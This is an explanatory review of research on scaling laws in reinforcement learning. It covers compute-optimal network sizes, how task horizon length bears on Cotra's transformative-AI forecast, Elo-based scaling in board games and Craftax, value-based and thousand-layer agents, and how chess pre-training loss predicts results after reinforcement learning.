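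Two of the environments had a measure that scaled smoothly without any conversion. In CoinRun, the agent either collects a coin or fails, and the ratio of failures to successes fell roughly as a power law in intrinsic performance, with exponents of 0.40 and 0.48 for the game's two difficulty modes. Ten times the compute therefore cut the ratio by 60% to 67%, whereas in pre-training it removes about a third of the reducible loss. This comparison favours reinforcement learning, but it compares failures in a simple game with loss on text, measured in nats. In the other environment, the competitive game Dota 2, the measure was a skill rating similar to Elo, although the fit did not hold for the strongest agents.

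### Similar exponents, very different coefficients

Hilton and colleagues trained agents in three environments. The first was Procgen, a collection of simple video games that generate new levels automatically. They used three of its games, StarPilot, CoinRun and FruitBot, each in an easy and a hard mode, and trained image-processing networks with about 19,000 to 10 million parameters for 200 million interactions. The second was a one-on-one version of Dota 2, where they trained networks with 512 to 134 million parameters for up to 82.6 billion interactions. The third was an artificial task that showed the agent handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset, and gave a reward of 1 for each correct label. All the agents learned with variants of PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm.

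The law implies that the best N for a budget C grows as C^(α_E/(α_N + α_E)), and the Chinchilla formula implies the same rule. The exponent was about 0.40 to 0.65 in Procgen, 0.66 to 0.80 in MNIST and 0.76 in Dota 2, compared with about 0.50 for language.

The table applies the fitted formulas to a budget of 8.6 × 10^15 FLOPs, which is within the range of the reinforcement learning experiments. The language row extrapolates the Chinchilla rule far below the scale at which Hoffmann and colleagues measured it.

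| Task | Exponent for best model size | Best number of parameters | Interactions or tokens it trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, immediate feedback | 0.80 | 10 million | 36 million |
| Language | 0.50 | 8.5 million | 170 million |
| FruitBot, hard | 0.42 | 140,000 | 29 million |
| StarPilot, hard | 0.54 | 115,000 | 35 million |
| CoinRun, easy | 0.46 | 67,000 | 61 million |
| Dota 2 | 0.76 | 24,000 | 45 billion |

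The differences between the exponents may not be real. Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.73 for language with methods similar to those of Hilton and colleagues, and more careful work later lowered that to about 0.50. Hilton and colleagues suggest that careful measurement might give 0.5 in every domain, and they consider their own results inconclusive. When they fitted CoinRun's failure ratio instead of intrinsic performance, the exponent rose from 0.46 to 0.53 in easy mode and from 0.43 to 0.48 in hard mode, so differences of this size between two games mean little.

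Hilton and colleagues worried most about the learning-rate schedule, because they took snapshots from a single training run instead of running a separate schedule for each budget. Porian and colleagues found that in language models the schedule mattered less than leaving the last layer out of the compute count. The reinforcement learning experiments also left parts of the network out of the count. When Hilton and colleagues made the Procgen networks deeper instead of wider, they excluded a final layer that would have held between 16% and 90% of the parameters, which made the best networks look much smaller.

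The coefficients differ by far more than measurement error can explain. MNIST with immediate feedback and Dota 2 have similar exponents, but training a network of a given size efficiently takes about 2,000 times longer on Dota 2. For comparison, earlier work on generative models found that small images need about 20 times as much training as language.

Network design accounts for some of the variation. An image-processing network applies each parameter at many positions in an image, so Procgen training used about 2,100 FLOPs per parameter for every interaction, compared with 8 for Dota 2 and 24 for MNIST. Hilton and colleagues suggest measuring the size of such networks by the FLOPs they need to process one input, which brought their results for wide and deep networks much closer together. But network design can't explain the gap between Dota 2 and MNIST.

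The difficulty of a game had no clear effect on the exponents. Hilton and colleagues suggest that people call a game easy when an agent gets a nearly perfect score with little compute, even if the last few points take much more. The relationship between score and compute does not affect the learning algorithm.

The calculations so far ignore the compute needed to run the game. If simulating one step takes as much compute as running a network with N_e parameters, total compute is proportional to (N + N_e) × E. With N_e at 100,000, shrinking a network from 20,000 parameters to 10,000 saves only 8% of the compute per step, but the smaller network needs more practice. Training a network that takes much less compute to run than its environment is therefore usually inefficient. Once the network is much larger than N_e, the original power law applies again.

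### How much practice people need

Larger networks need fewer interactions with the environment to reach the same return. The law also predicts how many an infinitely wide network would need, which allows a rough comparison with human learners. On StarPilot, such a network would match the final performance of the largest real network in about half as many interactions.

People learn from far fewer interactions. With the game slowed to three frames per second, a person averages about 20 points after a few episodes. The infinitely wide network would need 18 million interactions to do as well, about 10,000 times as many by Hilton and colleagues' estimate. For Dota 2, they crudely estimate that a person would need 50 to 500 hours of play to learn what such a network learns in 5 billion interactions, which would make people 100 to 1,000 times more efficient.

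The StarPilot comparison is unfair because the network has to learn to see, while the person already can. The Dota 2 comparison is fairer because that agent receives organised information about the game instead of raw images, but human players still bring a lifetime of relevant experience, and Hilton and colleagues expect the gap to be smaller for pre-trained models. All their networks started from random weights, so the study provides no evidence on *prediction*, the question of whether pre-training loss indicates how good an agent will become.

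The experiments also make reinforcement learning look less noisy than it often is, because Hilton and colleagues chose the three Procgen games partly for their smoother learning curves. They ran each Procgen experiment with three random seeds and Dota 2 with only one, and they never searched for the best combination of width and depth. They draw qualitative conclusions with some confidence but warn against relying on the precise constants.

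### Credit assignment and horizon length

The 2,000-fold gap may exist because feedback in Dota 2 arrives long after the actions that caused it, which makes credit assignment harder. The *task horizon length*, h, is the number of actions that share the credit for a reward. As h grows, the score an action receives depends on more events that are unrelated to it.

Hilton and colleagues used the MNIST environment to isolate this effect. The agent sees a new random digit at every step, so its answer has no influence on later digits or rewards. The ideal algorithm would judge each answer only by its own reward. The researchers deliberately made the algorithm add later rewards too, multiplying a reward that comes k steps later by γ^k, where

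γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1)

At h = 1, γ is 0, so each answer gets credit only for its own reward. At h = 256, γ is about 0.992, so a reward 100 steps later still counts for 46% of its value, and in this environment later rewards add only noise to an answer's credit.

The amount of noise follows from a short calculation. If each reward has variance v, a reward k steps later contributes γ^(2k) · v. Since the rewards are independent, their variances add up to v · γ²/(1 − γ²), which equals (v/4) · (h + 1/h − 2). The covariance matrix of the policy gradient, which describes how much the proposed update varies from one batch of data to the next, is therefore approximately

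Σ + Π · (h + 1/h − 2)

Here Σ is the noise that remains even with perfect credit assignment, and Π measures the noise from crediting actions with rewards they did not cause. Both are matrices that do not depend on h. The proof is informal, and it assumes a simple policy-gradient algorithm with separate networks for the policy and the value function.

Treating both as single numbers shows the pattern. Suppose that Σ is 1 and Π is 0.1.

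| Horizon length h | Gradient variance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 2.4 |
| 64 | 7.2 |
| 256 | 26.4 |

Averaging over twice as many interactions halves the variance, so an algorithm can compensate for 26 times the variance by using 26 times the data in each update. The number of interactions needed to reach a given accuracy should therefore be a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to h. The fixed amount dominates at short horizons, so going from h = 1 to 4 takes only about 20% more data in this example, while going from 64 to 256 takes 3.7 times as much.

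To test this, Hilton and colleagues counted the interactions that networks of different sizes needed to label 99% of the digits correctly. The counts closely followed a straight line in h, though the fit was worse for short horizons and larger networks. At the shortest horizons, the counts fell as h increased, which they attribute to poorly tuned training settings.

Once the horizon h is large, doubling it roughly doubles the compute for which a given network size is best. This changes the coefficient of the scaling law but not its exponent. The measured exponent fell from 0.80 at h = 1 to 0.66 at h = 256, but Hilton and colleagues think the lower figures are probably underestimates, because the larger networks had not trained long enough at the long horizons to reach the compute-efficient frontier.

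The calculation assumes that the timesteps are independent, which is false for most tasks. In Dota 2, an action changes what the agent sees next, and the agent has to explore, whereas the digit task requires no exploration. The digit task also doesn't need a long horizon, since setting γ to 0 removes the noise without hurting performance. In a real game, an agent that ignored later rewards would not take into account the later consequences of its actions.

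The horizon may also change during training. Hilton and colleagues speculate that the relevant horizon is the delay between the actions the agent is currently learning and their rewards. An agent might first learn to aim, with feedback in less than a second, and later learn strategy, with feedback many minutes away. If the horizon keeps growing, later improvements will need progressively more data, and the exponent could fall. The MNIST experiment can't test this because h stays fixed during each run.

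### From horizon length to a forecast

Hilton and colleagues addressed these results partly to a well-known forecast of when AI might transform the economy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train a model able to speed up economic growth about tenfold. She used the human brain as a guide to the model's size and scaling laws to estimate how much training it would need. Most of her estimates used the formula

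training compute = F × H × K · P^α

Here F is the compute the model uses per "subjective second", a second of thought or experience at roughly human speed. P is the number of parameters, and K · P^α is the number of training examples. H is the *effective horizon length*, the number of subjective seconds in each example.

Cotra defines effective horizon length more broadly than h, as the amount of data a model must process before it is possible to tell whether a small change has made it better or worse (quoted in AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*). Delayed, sparse or noisy rewards lengthen it, as do rare but important situations. A language model can learn from every token, so its effective horizon may be about a second. A model that gets useful feedback only once, after a year of work, would have an effective horizon of a year.

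Because H multiplies everything else, it can change the result enormously. Cotra's example is a model that learns new video games as quickly as a person. She assumes it needs 3 billion parameters and 10^11 FLOPs per subjective second, and she sets K to 1,700, α to 0.8 and the effective horizon to one hour. The table repeats her calculation with two other horizons, using her 2020 price of one dollar per 10^17 FLOPs.

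| Effective horizon length | Training compute in FLOPs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.5 × 10^21 | $65,000 |
| 1 hour | 2.3 × 10^25 | $230 million |
| 1 year | 2.0 × 10^29 | $2 trillion |

For the transformative model, Cotra assumed about 10^16 FLOPs per subjective second and 3 × 10^14 parameters. She called the horizon H her biggest source of uncertainty and considered everything from one second to several years plausible. Her median estimate of training compute was about 10^31 FLOPs for horizons of up to 17 minutes, 3 × 10^34 for horizons between 17 minutes and about 12 days, and 10^38 for longer ones. Most of this ten-million-fold difference comes from H, whose median rose from about 32 seconds in the shortest range to one year in the longest.

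Hilton and colleagues refine this formula by showing that the data needed may not be strictly proportional to the horizon. In the invented example above, lengthening h from 1 to 256 takes 26 times as much data, whereas a proportional rule would predict 256 times. The proportional rule overestimates by at most a factor of 10 in that example, at any horizon. That error would matter for a single project but is small within a range of ten million. Hilton and colleagues add that nobody knows whether the fixed part of the data requirement becomes negligible in realistic tasks.

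The exponents that Hilton and colleagues measured add another source of uncertainty. Cotra's formula implies that the best model size grows roughly as C^0.56, which is within their measured range of 0.40 to 0.80. A model a million times larger would need about 10^11 times the compute if the exponent is 0.56, 3 × 10^7 times if it is 0.80, and 10^15 times if it is 0.40. Measuring the exponent badly can therefore distort a long extrapolation as much as choosing the wrong horizon. Hilton and colleagues do not take their own range literally, but they stress how hard it is to measure the exponent precisely enough for such a forecast.

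Cotra's main argument for long horizons started from her view that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. OpenAI's Dota 2 system had trained on the equivalent of 7,000 years of play, while professional players train for a few years. She thought researchers were unlikely to design such an efficient learning method by hand, but they might train a model to learn by giving it many unfamiliar skills to master. Each training example would then last as long as it takes to master a skill. Evolution had selected animals for learning ability over generations lasting months or years, which suggested horizons of similar length.

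She also gave reasons why the horizon might be much shorter:

- People can judge an action immediately if they know what tends to work in the long run, much as parents reward children for doing homework.
- A long decision may consist of short reasoning steps that a model can learn separately.
- Skills learned on short problems may carry over to long ones. A model that has learned the rules of arithmetic on small numbers may also handle larger ones.
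- The long-horizon part of a task may be simple and need few examples. OpenAI's Dota 2 system played well with a horizon of about 2 minutes, although a game lasts about 20, largely because its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

The last reason can make a large difference. Suppose 999 of 1,000 training examples are one step long and teach an agent how to move its limbs, while the other is 10,000 steps long and teaches it which way to walk. The average length is then only about 11 steps.

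But the mixture of short and long examples is a guess. In one of Cotra's models, a fraction q of the examples has a one-second horizon, the same fraction of the remainder has a ten-second horizon, and so on up to a billion seconds. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long, if q is 0.2. She knew of no good way to decide between such models and noted that differing intuitions about them seemed to cause much of the disagreement over when transformative AI would arrive.

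By 2022, she thought short horizons were more likely. She had seen little evidence that anyone could train efficient learners with less compute than she had expected. But she now thought the first transformative models might not need to learn efficiently, because they could be transformative just by automating AI research. Models could do much of that work, particularly programming, after training on short tasks similar to the ones they would later perform.

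Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, argues that all three of Cotra's horizon ranges were probably wrong by at least a factor of ten. It rules out horizons of seconds because AI models can already do most tasks that take people seconds but are not transformative. It considers horizons of years unlikely because people can split most long projects into shorter tasks. The evidence against horizons of seconds comes from METR, which measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI models can complete at a given success rate.

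METR's time horizon describes the tasks that a finished model can do, while Cotra's effective horizon length, H, describes the examples used to train it. If short-horizon skills carry over to long tasks, as Cotra thought possible, a model trained mostly on short examples could complete tasks that take a person days. A long METR horizon therefore does not show that training needed long examples. The AI Futures Project draws on Cotra's idea to explain why models have struggled with long tasks, but acknowledges that its definition is somewhat different.

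Astral Codex Ten also argues that the error mattered little, because the highest and lowest estimates roughly cancelled out and the middle one was near the average. It blames most of the forecast's error on algorithmic progress, which Cotra had expected to make training about 30% more efficient each year. The actual figure was closer to 200%. Together with growth in spending and cheaper hardware, this raised effective compute by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6.

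That argument works for Cotra's weighted average, but not for a forecaster who relies on a single horizon. Her short-horizon and long-horizon medians differ by a factor of ten million. Closing that gap would take almost 13 years at the expected growth rate, and still about 7 at the actual rate.

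## Agents trained from scratch: skill ratings as the measure

Intrinsic performance avoids the arbitrary scale of a game's score, but forecasters can't use it to predict how well an agent will play if it trains with more compute than any existing agent. They can make that prediction with skill ratings, which depend only on who beats whom and, in board games, rise regularly with training compute.

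### Hex, Connect Four and Pentago

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, studied Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex can be played on a board of any size, so Jones could vary the difficulty of the problem as well as the size of the network.

The agents learned with AlphaZero, a DeepMind algorithm that trains a network to play a two-player game by having it play against itself. The network suggests moves and estimates who will win. A tree search uses those suggestions to look several moves ahead, and usually finds better moves than the network alone. Training then adjusts the network to imitate the search and predict the result of the game. Because the search provides a target for every move, AlphaZero gets much more feedback from each game than an algorithm that learns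 only from wins and losses.

Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 snapshots of them, and had the snapshots play about 700 million games. The results went into an Elo rating, the system that chess players use. If two players have ratings r_A and r_B, the chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of games, 200 points means 76%, and 400 points means 91%.

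A program fits the ratings by searching for the values that make the observed win rates between pairs of players most likely. Suppose A beats B in 64% of games and B beats C in 76%. Those rates correspond to gaps of 100 and 200 points, so the formula predicts that A beats C in 85% of games. If A actually wins only 80%, no ratings fit all three results exactly, and the program chooses the ratings that fit them best overall. Adding the same number to every rating doesn't change the predictions, so the zero point has to be chosen separately. Jones set it at perfect play, using a program that plays Hex perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9.

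The rating system assumes that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A will tend to beat C. This is false in rock-paper-scissors. Three players who always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively would all get the same rating, although each always beats one of the others and always loses to the other.

Jones found that, between random and perfect play, the best Elo rating in Hex rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. By the Elo formula, an agent with twice its opponent's compute should win about 70% of games, which Jones rounds to two thirds. The slope was the same on every board, but adding one row and one column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Fits to the small boards accurately predicted the results on larger ones. Meulemans and colleagues thought forecasts depended on this relationship between compute and the complexity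 of the problem, although Jones measured it only across versions of one game. Jones also found that ten times the training compute made up for about 15 times less search during play.

If an agent's rating r rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, its playing strength γ follows a power law in compute. Neumann and Gros (2022) pointed this out in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*. Rating and strength are related by r = 400 · log₁₀ γ, and the chance that A beats B is γ_A/(γ_A + γ_B). If the rating rises by c points for every tenfold increase in compute C, strength grows as C^(c/400).

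Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to line up five tokens and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. Playing strength grew with training compute C as C^0.55 in both games, or 220 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute. When training length was not a limit, strength grew with the number of parameters N as N^0.88 in Connect Four and N^0.87 in Pentago. These exponents imply that the best network size grows as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62, which matched the sizes of the best agents at each compute budget.

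At an exponent of 0.55, an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins only 59% of games, well below the figure for Hex. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference, but they changed only the width of their networks, while Jones changed both width and depth. The straight line ended once the agents were within about 10 points of a perfect Connect Four player, after which larger networks brought no further gain.

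Loss was a poor guide to playing strength in these experiments. Neumann and Gros used a perfect solver to label the winner and the best moves in a set of Connect Four positions, then measured the networks' errors. The error in predicting the winner barely changed with network size, falling slightly and then rising. The loss on moves fell, but stayed far from its minimum even for networks that played almost perfectly. This may be partly because the positions came from random play. A strong player seldom reaches such positions, so it has little need to evaluate them accurately.

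In a third game, Oware, the largest networks played worse than medium-sized ones. A larger network can represent any strategy that a smaller one can, so training must have failed. Neumann and Gros suspect the cause was encoding the board as counts of seeds instead of zeros and ones. They had seen the same failure in a toy problem, where they fixed it by letting a new network generate training games only after it had beaten the old one. So even for an algorithm that usually scales smoothly, a law fitted to small networks may fail on large ones because of a detail of the training method.

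### Tournaments for games with one player

Most tasks have no opponent, so Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind simulated a tournament in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. They reserved 1,024 levels of a game for testing and had every trained agent play them. For each pair of agents, each level counted as a match. The agent with the higher return won, and a tie counted as half a win for each. They used the win rates to calculate an Elo rating for every agent, with a random player at zero.

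Suppose agent A scores 12, 30 and 31 on three levels, and agent B scores 10, 29 and 60. B has the higher average, but A wins two of the three matches. Like intrinsic performance, the rating ignores how far apart two returns are, but it still depends on the reward in other ways, since doubling the points for only one skill could change which agents win. The gap between two ratings also depends on how much luck affects the results. If one agent scored one point more than its rival on every level, it would win every match, and the fitted gap would be unlimited even though the two were almost equally good.

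The researchers used StarPilot, which Hilton and colleagues had also studied, and Craftax, in which the agent explores automatically generated levels, gathers items and fights enemies. They trained all the agents with A2C, a policy-gradient algorithm with a value function.

Zheng and colleagues tried 49 combinations of batch size and learning rate on each of four network sizes at every compute budget to learn how these settings should change with compute. The best batch size grew with compute (C) as C^0.39 in StarPilot and C^0.26 in Craftax, while the best learning rate changed little. They then used laws fitted to budgets of up to 10^16 FLOPs to predict good settings for 10^17. The predicted settings performed nearly as well as the best ones found by searching, with average returns of 32.0 against 32.3 in StarPilot and 63.5 against 64.8 in Craftax.

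With these settings, the team trained networks of many sizes on each of several compute budgets, ten times each, and fitted a parabola to the ratings at each budget. The parabola's peak gives the best network size and rating for that budget. The team fitted their scaling laws to the peaks from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOPs and tested them on runs with ten and a hundred times as much compute.

| | StarPilot | Craftax |
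|---|---|---|
| Elo gained per tenfold compute | 241 | 224 |
| Exponent for best network size | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Predicted Elo at 10^18 FLOPs | 1,151.5 | 2,043.0 |
| Best Elo at 10^18 FLOPs | 1,110.7 | 2,087.5 |
| Predicted Elo at 10^19 FLOPs | 1,392.5 | 2,266.8 |
| Actual Elo at 10^19 FLOPs | 1,312.3 | 2,185.9 |

By these fits, an agent trained with ten times as much compute as another beats it on about 80% of StarPilot levels and 78% of Craftax levels. The slopes are close to the 220 points that Neumann and Gros found in their board games, but there is no reason to think a point means the same amount of skill in each game.

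The exponents for network size imply that ten times the compute should go to a network about 2.7 times larger, trained on about 3.7 times as much play. In StarPilot, the predicted size at 10^18 FLOPs was 31% too large, but using it lowered the rating by only 8 points. In Craftax, the prediction was within 3%. Zheng and colleagues trained a separate network for each budget, whereas Hilton and colleagues got their exponent of 0.54 for the hard version of StarPilot from snapshots of single runs. Zheng and colleagues' exponents are a little below 0.5, a value that may hold in every domain, but two games and one algorithm are too few to show whether it does.

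Average return was much harder to predict than Elo. In StarPilot, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fitted the smaller runs well but extrapolated poorly. In Craftax, it did not fit even the smaller runs, and its error at 10^18 FLOPs was huge. This is good evidence that Elo is the better measure for straight-line predictions. A curve with another shape, such as the one Tuyls and colleagues fitted to the returns of imitation agents, might have predicted return better, but Zheng and colleagues do not report trying one.

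### Two misses in the same direction

At 10^18 FLOPs, the prediction for StarPilot was 41 points too high and the one for Craftax was 45 too low. At 10^19, both were about 80 too high, so an agent with the predicted rating would beat the real one in about 61% of matches. The error looks larger in terms of compute, because each 10^19 run reached only the rating that the line predicts for about 4.5 × 10^18 FLOPs, less than half of what it used.

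Two predictions could miss in the same direction by chance. This would happen half the time if errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, and at 10^18, errors of 40 points occurred in both directions.

Part of the shortfall may also come from how the largest runs were set up. At 10^18 FLOPs, Zheng and colleagues tried seven network sizes in StarPilot and ten in Craftax, and compared the prediction with the best rating. At 10^19, they had enough compute to try only the size their law recommended. At 10^18, using the recommended size instead of the best one lowered the rating by 8 points in StarPilot and 25 in Craftax. A similar loss at 10^19 would explain about a tenth of the shortfall in StarPilot and a third in Craftax. The batch size and learning rate came from laws fitted only up to 10^17, so they may not have been the best choices either.

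The remaining possibility is that ratings rise more slowly at higher compute than the fitted lines predict. Among networks of the recommended size, the last tenfold increase in compute added 210 points in StarPilot and 123 in Craftax, while the fits predicted 241 and 224. Ratings must level off as agents approach perfect play, as they did in Connect Four, but this is a less obvious explanation in Craftax, where the best agent scored only 54.0% on the benchmark. Craftax therefore gives the stronger hint of diminishing returns, though its rating at 10^18 was above the fitted line, which makes the next gain look smaller.

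Training several network sizes at 10^19 FLOPs would show how much of the shortfall came from a poor choice of size. Until someone does this, forecasters should treat the straight line as slightly optimistic. In both games, the actual gain over the whole hundredfold extrapolation was still a little over 80% of the predicted gain, so the forecast was accurate enough to plan a training run.

The large Craftax run also set a record, scoring 54.0% against the previous best published result of 20.6%. But it trained on 135 billion frames of play, while the earlier agent used 4 billion. The researchers were trying to make the best use of compute, and the record is not evidence that their agent learns more from each frame.

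### When a smaller network overtakes a larger one

The trend in Craftax is irregular at lower compute budgets and becomes smooth only at higher ones. When Zheng and colleagues compared two network sizes at lower budgets, the larger one did better at 10^14 FLOPs, the smaller one at 3 × 10^14, and the larger one again at 10^15. The best network size therefore did not always grow with compute.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the reversal to a rule of the game. On most levels, the agent must defeat at least eight enemies to unlock the door to the next level. On the opening level, the door to the dungeon is always open, so fighting earns rewards but is not necessary. That door is hard to reach because it is surrounded by stone inside a mountain, so the agents learned to fight first. When they later learned to enter the dungeon, which is worth more, they stopped fighting.

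A network needs more capacity to add a skill, but it can reuse existing capacity when it replaces one. In that case, a smaller network has the advantage because it can train on more frames with the same compute. In supervised training, by contrast, the old examples stay in the dataset, so the network must keep fitting them while it learns new ones.

The timing supports this account. Up to 10^14 FLOPs, agents of both sizes rarely entered the dungeon and improved mainly by fighting. At 3 × 10^14, they entered it and avoided battles. But Zheng and colleagues present the explanation as a conjecture. They did not, for example, lock the first door to see whether the reversal disappeared. They connect the explanation to *Ray interference*, a known problem in which learning from one source of reward suppresses learning from another.

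They conclude that no single scaling law is likely to hold for arbitrary environments. The pattern depends on how the game's rewards interact with the learning algorithm, and a different algorithm might not show it. A designer could presumably build a game with many such switches, so that the best network size rose and fell repeatedly. Their own results show that laws for particular environments can still be useful, but the range of budgets used to fit them matters. They left the 10^14 runs out of their Craftax fits after seeing the reversal, and someone who had only those small runs could not have known which of them to trust. Small runs also could not reveal a similar switch that occurs only at a larger budget.

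### Value-based methods

Policy-gradient algorithms usually discard each batch of experience after a few updates. Value-based methods, which learn a Q function, can store experience and train on it many times. The developer can therefore also choose how many updates to make per new interaction. This number is called the *updates-to-data ratio*, σ.

These methods have a reputation for instability, but Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, found regular behaviour in three algorithms on 12 simulated control tasks. The number of interactions D needed to reach a given return was approximately

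D(σ) = D_min + (b/σ)^α

where D_min, b and α are fitted constants. D_min is the experience the agent needs however thoroughly it studies it. If α were 0.5, four times as many updates per interaction would halve the remaining part. But with the batch size unchanged, total compute would at least double, because each interaction now takes four times the compute and the agent needs at least half as many of them. A developer can therefore save practice by spending compute, at a rate that small experiments predict.

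The prediction worked only when the batch size and learning rate changed with σ. More updates on the same data make the network overfit and leave it less able to learn new targets. Smaller batches reduce the overfitting, and a lower learning rate helps preserve the network's ability to learn. Rybkin and colleagues fitted both adjustments as power laws, then successfully predicted the best σ for budgets larger than those in the fit.

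Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, added a term for the number of parameters N:

D(σ, N) = D_min + (a/σ)^α + (b/N)^β

The result has the same form as the Chinchilla law but predicts the required amount of practice instead of the loss. Its average error over four tasks was 10.0% on the combinations used for the fit, 14.9% on new combinations within their range and 18.0% on combinations outside it. Using extra compute only for more updates required 26% more data than the recommended mixture, and using it only for a larger network required 11% more. The constants differed between tasks, so each new task needs its own small experiments.

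Fu and colleagues also found a form of overfitting that ordinary supervised learning lacks. Large batches made small networks worse, and large networks better, at estimating returns in situations held out from training. In value-based learning the network helps produce its own targets. A small network produces bad targets, and a large batch makes it fit them more closely. To check this, the team trained a second network that copied the targets without influencing them. The second network generalised badly when a small network had produced the targets, even if the second network was large.

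A developer can use these laws to divide a budget between practice and compute, but not to predict the return that budget will produce. Both teams considered return too irregular to extrapolate and used the size of the budget in its place, assuming that a larger budget leads to a higher return. Their agents collected new experience as they learned, in simulated control tasks where value-based methods are known to work. Neither team tested very long tasks with fixed data, where Park and colleagues found that similar methods failed.

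### Networks a thousand layers deep

Reinforcement learning agents that receive measurements such as joint positions usually have two to five layers, while large language models can have more than a hundred. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained agents with up to 1,024 layers to reach goals in simulated mazes and robot tasks. Agents with 64 layers performed 2 to 50 times as well as agents with 4, but on many tasks performance improved in jumps rather than steadily as depth increased.

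Their method, *contrastive reinforcement learning*, gets more feedback from each attempt than a pass-or-fail reward provides. The critic, a network that judges actions, receives a situation, an action and a set of possible later situations, and is trained to identify the one that followed in the same attempt. Choosing correctly among 512 equally likely candidates would supply 9 bits of information, and this training can use every step, even in attempts that never reach the goal. The policy then learns to choose actions that the critic associates with reaching the goal.

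Performance jumped at different depths in different tasks, such as 8 layers in one maze for a four-legged robot and 64 in a maze for a humanoid. In a simpler humanoid task, an agent with 4 layers threw itself towards the goal, while one with 16 walked upright. In the humanoid maze, an agent with 256 layers learned to vault over a wall.

Part of the abruptness may come from the score, which counts how many of 1,000 time steps the agent spends near the goal, so an agent that learns to cover half the distance gains no points. Very low starting scores also inflate the improvement ratios. The Decoder's *RL agents go from face-planting to parkour*, a news report on the study, reports a more than 1,000-fold improvement on the hardest task. Since the score cannot exceed 1,000, the 4-layer agent must have averaged less than one time step near the goal. The differences in behaviour are still real,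 and a forecaster with only the results for shallow networks would not have predicted them.

To separate gains due to better exploration from gains due to better learning, Wang and colleagues had one agent collect experience while a deep network and a shallow one both learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow. Greater depth therefore helped an agent learn from good experience but could not make up for poor exploration.

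The benefit of depth also depended on the algorithm. Standard value-based methods did not improve beyond four layers and sometimes got worse. Contrastive learning gained little from depth when it used a fixed dataset. Even where depth helped, training became unstable at the largest size, so the "1,024-layer" agent had 1,024 layers in its critic networks but 512 in its policy.

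## Predicting performance after reinforcement learning from pre-training loss

Agents trained from scratch have no pre-training loss, so they can't be used to test whether it predicts performance after reinforcement learning. A direct test would be to pre-train many models, give them all the same reinforcement learning and compare the results. This would be extremely expensive with large language models trained on text. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) made the test affordable by using chess.

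### A language model of chess

Shen and colleagues wrote each chess move as four tokens from a vocabulary of 81: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it goes to, and a marker for special events such as check or castling. They collected 54 billion tokens of games that people played on Lichess in 2022, and trained transformers of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the next token. The loss on new games followed a Chinchilla-type formula with an irreducible loss of 0.412.

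The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to train the models on 33,000 chess puzzles, each with one correct sequence of moves. For every puzzle, a pre-trained model with 200 million parameters sampled dozens of possible continuations. They merged these into a tree, wrote out the branches one after another and put the best continuation at the end. The models learned to list possible continuations before choosing a move, much as a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

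The last stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO, with eight attempts at each puzzle. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution, and a wrong move ended it with a reward of 0. Shen and colleagues applied this stage to models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters, starting from checkpoints with different amounts of pre-training. This gave 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning. They fitted their law to pass@1 on 554 fairly hard test puzzles, where no model was close to a perfect score.

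### The joint law

The law has two parts:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is pass@1 after C_RL FLOPs of reinforcement learning. L is the pre-training loss, N is the number of parameters and T is the number of pre-training tokens. C_ref is a fixed reference compute, which Shen and colleagues set at 10^20 FLOPs. When C_RL equals C_ref, the term in brackets is zero, so f(L) is pass@1 at the reference compute. The slope g(N, T) is the gain in pass@1 from ten times as much reinforcement learning compute.

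The fitted level is

f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85 · e^(−12.85·L)

and the slope g is a constant plus one term for log₁₀ T and another for log₁₀ N. Ten times as many pre-training tokens add roughly 1.7 percentage points to the slope, about twice as much as ten times as many parameters.

For a model with a loss of 0.50, e^(−12.85 × 0.50) is 0.00162 and f(L) is 0.242, so the law predicts a pass@1 of 24.2% after 10^20 FLOPs of reinforcement learning. If the slope is 0.038, then at 10^19 FLOPs the bracket is −1 and the prediction falls to 20.4%.

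The next table repeats the calculation for three illustrative losses, using the curves that Shen and colleagues fitted at different amounts of reinforcement learning.

| Pre-training loss | Before reinforcement learning | After 10^18 FLOPs | After 10^19 FLOPs | After 10^20 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 6% | 9% | 12% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 10% | 17% | 20% | 24% |
| 0.45 | 17% | 32% | 38% | 43% |

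Models with lower pre-training loss start reinforcement learning with higher scores and improve faster. In the actual runs, the rank correlation between loss and pass@1 strengthened from -0.93 at 10^16 FLOPs of reinforcement learning to -0.99 at 10^20. Loss predicted the final score better than the starting score, with an exponential curve in L explaining 70% of the variation in pass@1 before reinforcement learning and about 98% at 10^20 FLOPs. One curve fitted all four model sizes, which is good evidence that loss *predicts* performance after reinforcement learning.

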